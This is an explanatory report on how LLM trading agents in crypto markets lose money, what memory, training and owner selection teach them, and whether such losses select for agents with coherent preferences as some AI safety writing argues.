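All five models had smaller tail losses with memory, but three earned less. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times and kept only one note, so its improvement probably had little to do with accumulated experience. The models traded in the same markets over the same month, so their results are less independent than five separate tests would be.

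In DX's Hyperliquid fleet, agents that wrote to memory more often did worse, with a correlation of −0.20. Losing agents may have had more to write about, but Barton and colleagues also found clear faults in the memories. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy, which it was still citing three weeks later. About two thirds of memory operations were attempts to condense the notes, but 40% of those made the file longer.

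*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong lesson can also reinforce itself. If an agent concludes after one loss that a certain token always falls, it will avoid that token and never find out that it was wrong.

The fleet's agents showed little sign of becoming more cautious after losing money. Each step up on the owner's five-point risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4x, while recent profits or losses had no comparable effect. Sandwich attacks would be even harder to learn from, because an agent that gets a poor price may have no record showing that an attacker caused it. The agent also can't switch to a private channel unless its developer has provided a way to do so.

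### Training on trading records

The model behind DX Terminal Pro did not change during the event, so the losses there could not affect its weights. Barton and colleagues briefly mention that the DX Research Group has since trained a model on 41,203 recorded agent turns. Its score on the group's own test of trading decisions improved from 119 to 96 (lower is better). This early result does not show that the model would lose less money.

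Developers can also train models on other people's trades. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes small models trained on 512 popular Polymarket questions, with the market price as the correct answer. They forecast better than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this training rewards a model for agreeing with the market, while a trader makes money by recognising when the market is wrong.

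Simulations make it easier to identify which decisions helped. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a model trained to run a simulated business that buys perishable goods. Several runs started from the same saved day, so the training could reward decisions that worked better than the alternatives. On a simulated business not used in training, the trained model lost $4,495 and the untrained one lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance.

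Developers can replay recorded prices, but they can't rerun a real market from an earlier day to see how other traders would have reacted to a different trade. This matters most in small pools, where an agent's own purchase moves the price, and for sandwich attacks, which depend on what the agent does.

### When owners withdraw their money

A population of agents could improve even if no individual agent learned, if owners withdrew money from worse agents and moved it to better ones. This works only if an agent's past results predict its future ones. Suppose 1,000 agents each have an even chance of making money in any week, and owners close every agent that has a losing week. After five weeks, about 31 agents remain, all with perfect records, but each still has an even chance of making money in the sixth.

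The DX agents' results looked much like this. Two tests of whether performance carried over from one period to the next gave correlations of about 0.02 and 0.07, both within the range expected by chance. Closing the losing agents would therefore probably have done little to improve later returns. It might still have reduced liquidations by removing dangerous settings, because most liquidations came from momentum agents set to trade as often as possible.

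It is unclear whether owners selected agents in this way. Owners withdrew most of their ETH from DX Terminal Pro, but the event had a fixed end, so those with successful agents had reason to withdraw too. In the Hyperliquid fleet, most agents were inactive at any one time, and owners may have abandoned them because of losses, boredom or a new idea. Researchers could test for selection by checking whether owners were more likely to withdraw after a loss, and whether the agents they kept did better afterwards.

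## Do these losses punish incoherent preferences or narrow incompetence?

These losses mostly punish narrow incompetence. A trader who learned one or two facts about how these markets work could avoid the typical loss without changing any preference, and nobody appears to have documented a true money pump in them. This counts against an argument, common in writing about advanced AI, that exploitation eliminates all but coherent agents.

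### From sure losses to coherent survivors

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent with incoherent preferences will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. Somebody will find those trades and offer them.
3. Agents that lose money this way either change or run out of money.
4. The agents that survive are therefore coherent.

A "coherent" agent here usually means one that acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists call this maximising expected utility. It requires more than having no circular preferences.

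*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a well-known case for the first step. Its first example is a money pump like the one described earlier, with pizza toppings in place of tokens. Someone with circular preferences pays a penny and ends up with the slice they started with. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because another available strategy, keeping the first slice, would have done strictly better.

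The same thing can happen without money. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, and trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges. She then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, ending with 5 apples and 1 orange. She gave up 4 apples for each orange she received and got back only 2 or 3 for each one she traded away, so anyone who likes apples at all would have done better by not trading. To rule out such losses, Alice needs consistent exchange rates between fruits, and utility is a common unit for those rates. The argument doesn't determine which fruit she should prefer.

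Yudkowsky adds that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. A very capable agent might still look coherent to people, because they couldn't find its remaining mistakes.

### Do theorems support the first step?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems usually cited for the first step don't prove it:

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
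|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences obey four rules | Any mention of losing money |
| Dutch book | An agent will accept bets that lose for certain exactly when its probabilities are inconsistent | Any limit on its preferences |
| Complete class | An agent avoids dominated strategies exactly when it maximises expected utility | A reason to accept two of the four rules, which the theorem assumes |

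Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the rule that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

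A gap can cost money. If this person holds the egg and a dollar, they might swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down, so the person would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), it knows which offers are coming, and it can plan backwards from them.

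The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended completeness by arguing that only the options still ahead should affect a rational choice. Thornley replies in a footnote that this may be a rule of rationality, but advanced AI systems won't necessarily follow it. The policy does have a practical weakness for AI trading agents, because they have to remember what they turned down. A model that sees only its current holdings and today's prices can't follow it.

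One reader answered Thornley with a small theorem. Let $a(i,j)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation $i$ to situation $j$, and suppose the amounts around any loop never add up to more than zero. If the agent would pay to go from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, then $a(3,1)$ must be negative, so it would demand money to go back to 1. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Another critic of Thornley's essay finds completeness reasonable and asks for an example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it.

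The small theorem covers the most important case for a trading agent. If the agent's preferences are cyclic and stay fixed, someone can take its money. The argument's first step therefore holds for cyclic preferences, though not for every departure from expected utility.

### Would anybody run the pump?

A money pump also needs someone to operate it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a link between coherence and the pursuit of goals. But in a passage that Thornley quotes, Grace acknowledges that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would do worse.

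Cotton similarly argues that an inconsistency in prices can last indefinitely if every way of finding it costs at least as much as exploiting it would earn after fees. A market may therefore offer no sure profit to ordinary traders but plenty to better-equipped ones. Whether something looks coherent depends on who is looking for mistakes, as in Yudkowsky's remark about very capable agents.

Sandwiching a trade is easier for a searcher than money-pumping an agent with cyclic preferences, because a single pending transaction contains the tokens, the amount and the worst acceptable price. To pump the agent, the searcher would have to learn at least three of its preferences and supply a series of swaps before its preferences changed. The agent might also use a public pool instead of the searcher's offers. Searchers would probably profit much more from looking for simpler mistakes.

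Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, makes a different objection. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so showing that an agent maximises utility doesn't show that it has goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds a point that applies to blockchain records. Every possible history of trades is consistent with coherence, because the agent might rank exactly that history above all others. For example, an agent that pays 3 USDC each time it trades in a circle may prefer making those trades to keeping the money.

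A common reply is that training would remove such tastes. If developers reward a system for its final results, a version that wastes money by trading in circles will score worse than one that doesn't. This depends on what the developers reward, but it applies fairly well to trading agents, since most owners presumably want more money. Given that goal, some patterns of trading do count against an agent.

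### A test for incoherence

A loss is evidence of incoherent preferences only if the agent would still incur it after being told every relevant fact about the mechanism. This test rests on Thornley's point that an agent may follow a dominated strategy because it doesn't know which trades are coming or can't reason far enough ahead. In those cases, its preferences may still be coherent.

The relevant facts include the fees, who can see a pending trade, and how others can respond to it. They don't include future prices, because anyone who knew those would avoid every bad bet, and the test would then excuse every loss.

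An agent with coherent preferences can still lose money. It may accept a loss in return for something it values, or knowingly take a risk that turns out badly. To show incoherence, a researcher would also have to show that the agent could have been certain of doing better by its own standards, using only what it knew at the time.

| Who loses | What to tell them | Likely response | Best explanation of the loss |
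|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiched trader | Searchers can read the minimum and push the price down to it | Lower the tolerance or trade privately | Ignorance, or a bad default |
| Passive liquidity provider | Arbitrageurs trade against out-of-date prices | Withdraw, or stay for the fees | Ignorance, or a cost knowingly accepted |
| Over-leveraged agent | How far the price can move before liquidation | Often none | A fixed setting, or a taste for risk |
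| Agent trading in a circle | Each lap costs about 0.9% and ends where it began | Unknown | Incoherence, if it carries on with no new information |

Uniswap came close to running this test on sandwiched traders when it changed a default setting in March 2023. Traders who kept the default lost about 90% less afterwards, and nothing suggests that their preferences had changed. The test was inexact because the developers corrected the setting without informing anyone, but the result shows how much of the loss came from the setting.

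A liquidity provider who learns about LVR can reasonably stay or withdraw. In version 2 pools, the fees often exceeded the loss. In a losing version 3 pool, an informed provider who stayed would be making a poor investment on average, but not a certain loss, so staying would not prove incoherent preferences.

The over-leveraged agents are more troubling, because knowing how close they were to liquidation did not help. Agents on Hyperliquid calculated this distance for 45% of new positions but made those positions no smaller than the others. Barton and colleagues trace the leverage to the owners' settings. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, and when an owner's written strategy named a figure, the agent followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84).

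This makes it unclear whose preferences the trades reflect. The model did the arithmetic, but the owner had chosen the risk, and some owners may have wanted a small chance of a large gain. The clearest sign of a mistake is that median leverage was 5x in both calm and volatile markets, which an owner who wanted steady risk would not choose. Still, using the same leverage in all conditions is crude but not contradictory, and most positions were never liquidated, so the agents did not accept a certain loss.

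Only the agent that trades in a circle faces a certain loss. If it stops when someone tells it about the fees, it had probably lost track of its trades. If it points to news that arrived between the swaps, it changed its mind. Its preferences are incoherent only if it wants nothing but money, knows it will end up with 0.9% less of the token it started with, and makes the trades anyway.

### An exchange that can't be pumped but still loses

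A fee-free AMM passes the money-pump test perfectly. In Cotton's notation, a market maker whose prices depend only on its inventory $q$ charges $C(q+s)-C(q)$ for a trade of size $s$. If several trades take the inventory from $q_0$ to $q_1$, then to $q_2$ and back to $q_0$, the charges add up to

$$[C(q_1)-C(q_0)]+[C(q_2)-C(q_1)]+[C(q_0)-C(q_2)]=0.$$

A trader who makes a round trip breaks even, whatever the route. This is why the trader who sold 47.62 ETH straight back to the example pool received exactly 100,000 USDC.

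The pool still loses to arbitrageurs when prices move in other markets. In the earlier example, where ETH rose to 2,200 USDC and fell back, arbitrageurs made about 9,300 USDC even though the pool ended with the tokens it started with.

By the proposed test, the pool's problem is missing information, specifically the current price on other exchanges. A reliable source for that price would remove most of the loss without changing how the pool ranks any pair of outcomes.

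Cotton also describes a market maker that is coherent but far too generous. For example, it might pay traders 50 cents a share to take either side of a bet whose payoff is between −$1 and +$1. No trader is sure to profit, because the bet could lose the full dollar. But a trader who thinks the payoff averages zero expects to make 50 cents a share, and can buy as many shares as they like. Coherence rules out only guaranteed losses, and most of the money lost in trading is lost on uncertain bets.

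### Three predictable wallets on Base

Consistency can even attract an exploiter. *No Place to Hide* describes three wallets on Base that followed a script in February 2025. About every two minutes, one of them spent a similar amount of WETH on a different token, over 230 times in total. A bot bought each token shortly before the expected purchase and sold it shortly after.

Three consecutive purchases show the pattern:

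| Token | Wallet spent (WETH) | Bot paid (WETH) | Bot received (WETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANNON | 0.0758 | 0.000688 | 0.000726 |
| GROK3 AI | 0.0703 | 0.000726 | 0.000763 |
| DEEPSEEK | 0.0985 | 0.000763 | 0.000819 |

The bot put the proceeds of each attack into the next, and its stake grew by 19% in about four minutes. But across all 239 of its attacks, it made only $206 before fees, less than a dollar per attack.

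Outsiders could not normally see pending trades on Base, so the researchers conclude that the bot predicted the purchases from the wallets' past behaviour. Two details fit this explanation. The bot always placed its trades in separate blocks, as a trader working from a schedule would. Its success rate was also only 51%, compared with at least 80% for the other three bots on Base, and a bot that can see its victim's trade should do better. The bot also had to guess which token came next, so the script probably bought the tokens in an order that an observer could learn.

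Nothing about these purchases suggests that the wallets' owner had circular preferences. An owner who learned about the bot could vary the timing, amounts or order of the purchases and keep buying the same tokens for the same reasons. In the simulation by Ye and colleagues, moderate variation of this kind cut an attacker's accuracy from 100% to 54%. If agents learned anything from losses like these, it would be to behave less predictably, which is almost the opposite of what the coherence argument predicts.

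### When the same model makes different choices

Language models already make inconsistent choices. In June 2026, in the three-model comparison described earlier, the DX Research Group gave each model 280 recorded market situations three times each. The group removed the option of doing nothing, so the models had to choose an asset and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. Barton and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations and the two versions of Qwen 3.7 in about 90% to 95%.

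These changes did not measurably worsen the models' results. Their choices ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentiles of the available options, where random picking would give the 50th.

A model can give different answers to the same question without having incoherent preferences. The owners' strategies were general, as Barton and colleagues point out, and several trades could satisfy the same strategy. A model that ranks those trades equally can pick any of them. The software also selected the models' words partly at random, so identical answers were not guaranteed.

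If a model picks at random among $k$ equally good trades, the chance that three picks all match is $1/k^2$. Its choice would therefore change in 89% of situations with three such trades and 94% with four, which is close to the Qwen models' results. A model that picked its favourite trade 87% of the time, and a single alternative otherwise, would change its choice in about 35% of situations, as Claude Fable 5 did. The real models may not have worked this way, but circular preferences aren't needed to explain their rates of change.

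The replay test could not have revealed circular preferences because it never let the model swap one position for another. Each of the three runs was a separate choice with no memory of the others, so the model had no earlier position to trade and could not complete a cycle of trades.

Inconsistency can still lose an agent money. Swapping one random pick for another costs nothing on average, so a test of models with no measurable skill can't show what inconsistency would cost a skilled one. Live trading also adds fees. An agent on DX Terminal Pro that sold one token for ETH and bought another would pay 2.3% twice, or about 4.5% of the money involved. If it did this every five minutes because its preferences were too weak to settle on a token, it would lose half of its money in about 75 minutes. It could avoid most of that loss by keeping its current token unless another was clearly better.

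Thornley discusses a similar rule, proposed by John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. The rule protects the agent from being led, trade by trade, to a worse version of what it had. But it may also keep the agent from reaching a better version, if getting there requires trading for something it doesn't strictly prefer.

### What does market-selection theory prove?

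The last part of the coherence argument is that losers disappear and leave coherent agents behind. Two economists made similar arguments about firms in the 1950s, though neither proved a theorem. Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that the firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons, and that some of them may just be lucky. A firm doesn't need the best possible strategy to survive, as long as it does well enough against its rivals. Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that surviving firms would behave as if they maximised profit, because the others would run out of resources.

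Later economists modeled people who bet against each other repeatedly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and traders divide all their money between heads and tails on every toss. An accurate trader puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails. A naive trader thinks the coin is fair and splits the money equally. Whatever the odds, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the naive trader's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the coin lands heads, and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it lands tails. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the ratio is about 7.5 times what it was at the start.

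The naive trader is coherent. Their probabilities sum to 100%, and nobody could sell them a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose. They fall behind because they treat a biased coin as fair.

A small trader who joins this market knowing the true odds and wanting the highest possible average wealth will stake everything on heads as long as a share that pays $1 on heads costs less than 60 cents. The first tails ruins them, and they have only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten tosses. They are coherent and well informed, yet they will probably disappear long before the naive trader does. Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a general version of this in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). When all traders reinvest the same share of their wealth, wealth shifts towards those whose bets come closest to maximising its long-run growth rate, and a trader can maximise expected utility with accurate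 beliefs and still lose out.

Alvaro Sandroni reached a result more favorable to accurate traders in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). In Sandroni's model, traders choose how much to save and never risk being left with nothing. If they are equally patient and can bet on every possible outcome, those with the most accurate predictions end up with the wealth, whatever their appetite for risk.

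Blume and Easley extended this in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). For repeated independent events in an economy of limited size, a trader's long-run prospects depend on

$$\log \beta - D,$$

where $\beta$ measures patience (the weight the trader gives to the next period compared with this one) and $D$ measures how far their probabilities are from the true ones. Traders with a lower score than somebody else eventually lose almost everything. In the coin example, $D$ is 0 for the accurate trader and about 0.020 for the naive one. If the naive trader has a patience of 0.99 and the accurate one 0.97, the naive trader narrowly wins. Blume and Easley also showed that when some bets are unavailable, traders with wrong beliefs can survive and even drive out those with correct ones.

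In these results, the market selects for accuracy, patience or fast growth, depending on the assumptions, but none of them shows that markets select for coherence. In Sandroni's model and in Blume and Easley's later one, every trader maximises expected utility from the start, so the traders who disappear are coherent too.

Crypto markets also fit the assumptions badly. Traders can't bet on every outcome that affects them, and owners keep adding money and launching new agents, so the losers are replaced. Selection on small differences is slow as well. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time instead of 60%, the accurate trader would need about 10,000 tosses to pull ahead by the same factor of 7.5. At one bet every five minutes, that would take 35 days, longer than DX Terminal Pro lasted.

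### What would a real money pump look like?

A researcher looking for incoherent preferences would start with sequences of trades in which a single decision-maker returns to the same holdings with less money. Many such loops happen by chance. An agent that holds one of three tokens and repeatedly swaps it for one of the other two at random will pass through all three and return to the first in a quarter of its three-swap sequences. The researcher would have to find more loops than random swapping would produce, and show that no news or price change between the swaps explained them.

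An experiment would give a clearer answer. With market conditions held fixed, a researcher could offer a model a swap from A to B for 1 USDC, then from B to C, and then from C to A, repeating each offer many times in separate runs. A model that accepted each offer at random half the time would accept all three in a row 12.5% of the time. If it accepted each offer 90% of the time, that figure would be 73%, and the high acceptance rates would be strong evidence of a circular preference.

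The researcher would then test the model with full information by showing it the whole series of offers, telling it that it would end with the same token and 3 USDC less, and asking again. If the model refused, its earlier mistake was a failure to look ahead, which a developer could fix by keeping a record of recent trades in the prompt. If it still accepted, and its only instruction was to make money, its preferences would be incoherent, and others could exploit them.

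To find a money pump in live markets, a researcher would also need to identify someone who made the offers and collected the money. A loop of trades through public pools shows only that the agent paid fees to liquidity providers, who did not know its preferences. It would be evidence of a deliberate pump if a counterparty traded with the same agent at every step, offered it prices that others did not get, and stopped when the agent's model or prompt changed.

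Public ledgers record the trades but not the information the model was given. Barton and colleagues propose that every order carry a record of the market information, prompt version and settings behind it, which would let researchers replay each decision in a suspicious loop of trades. The DX Research Group publishes summaries of its Hyperliquid data but withholds the raw records because they identify users, so for now only the group could search those agents' histories for a money pump.
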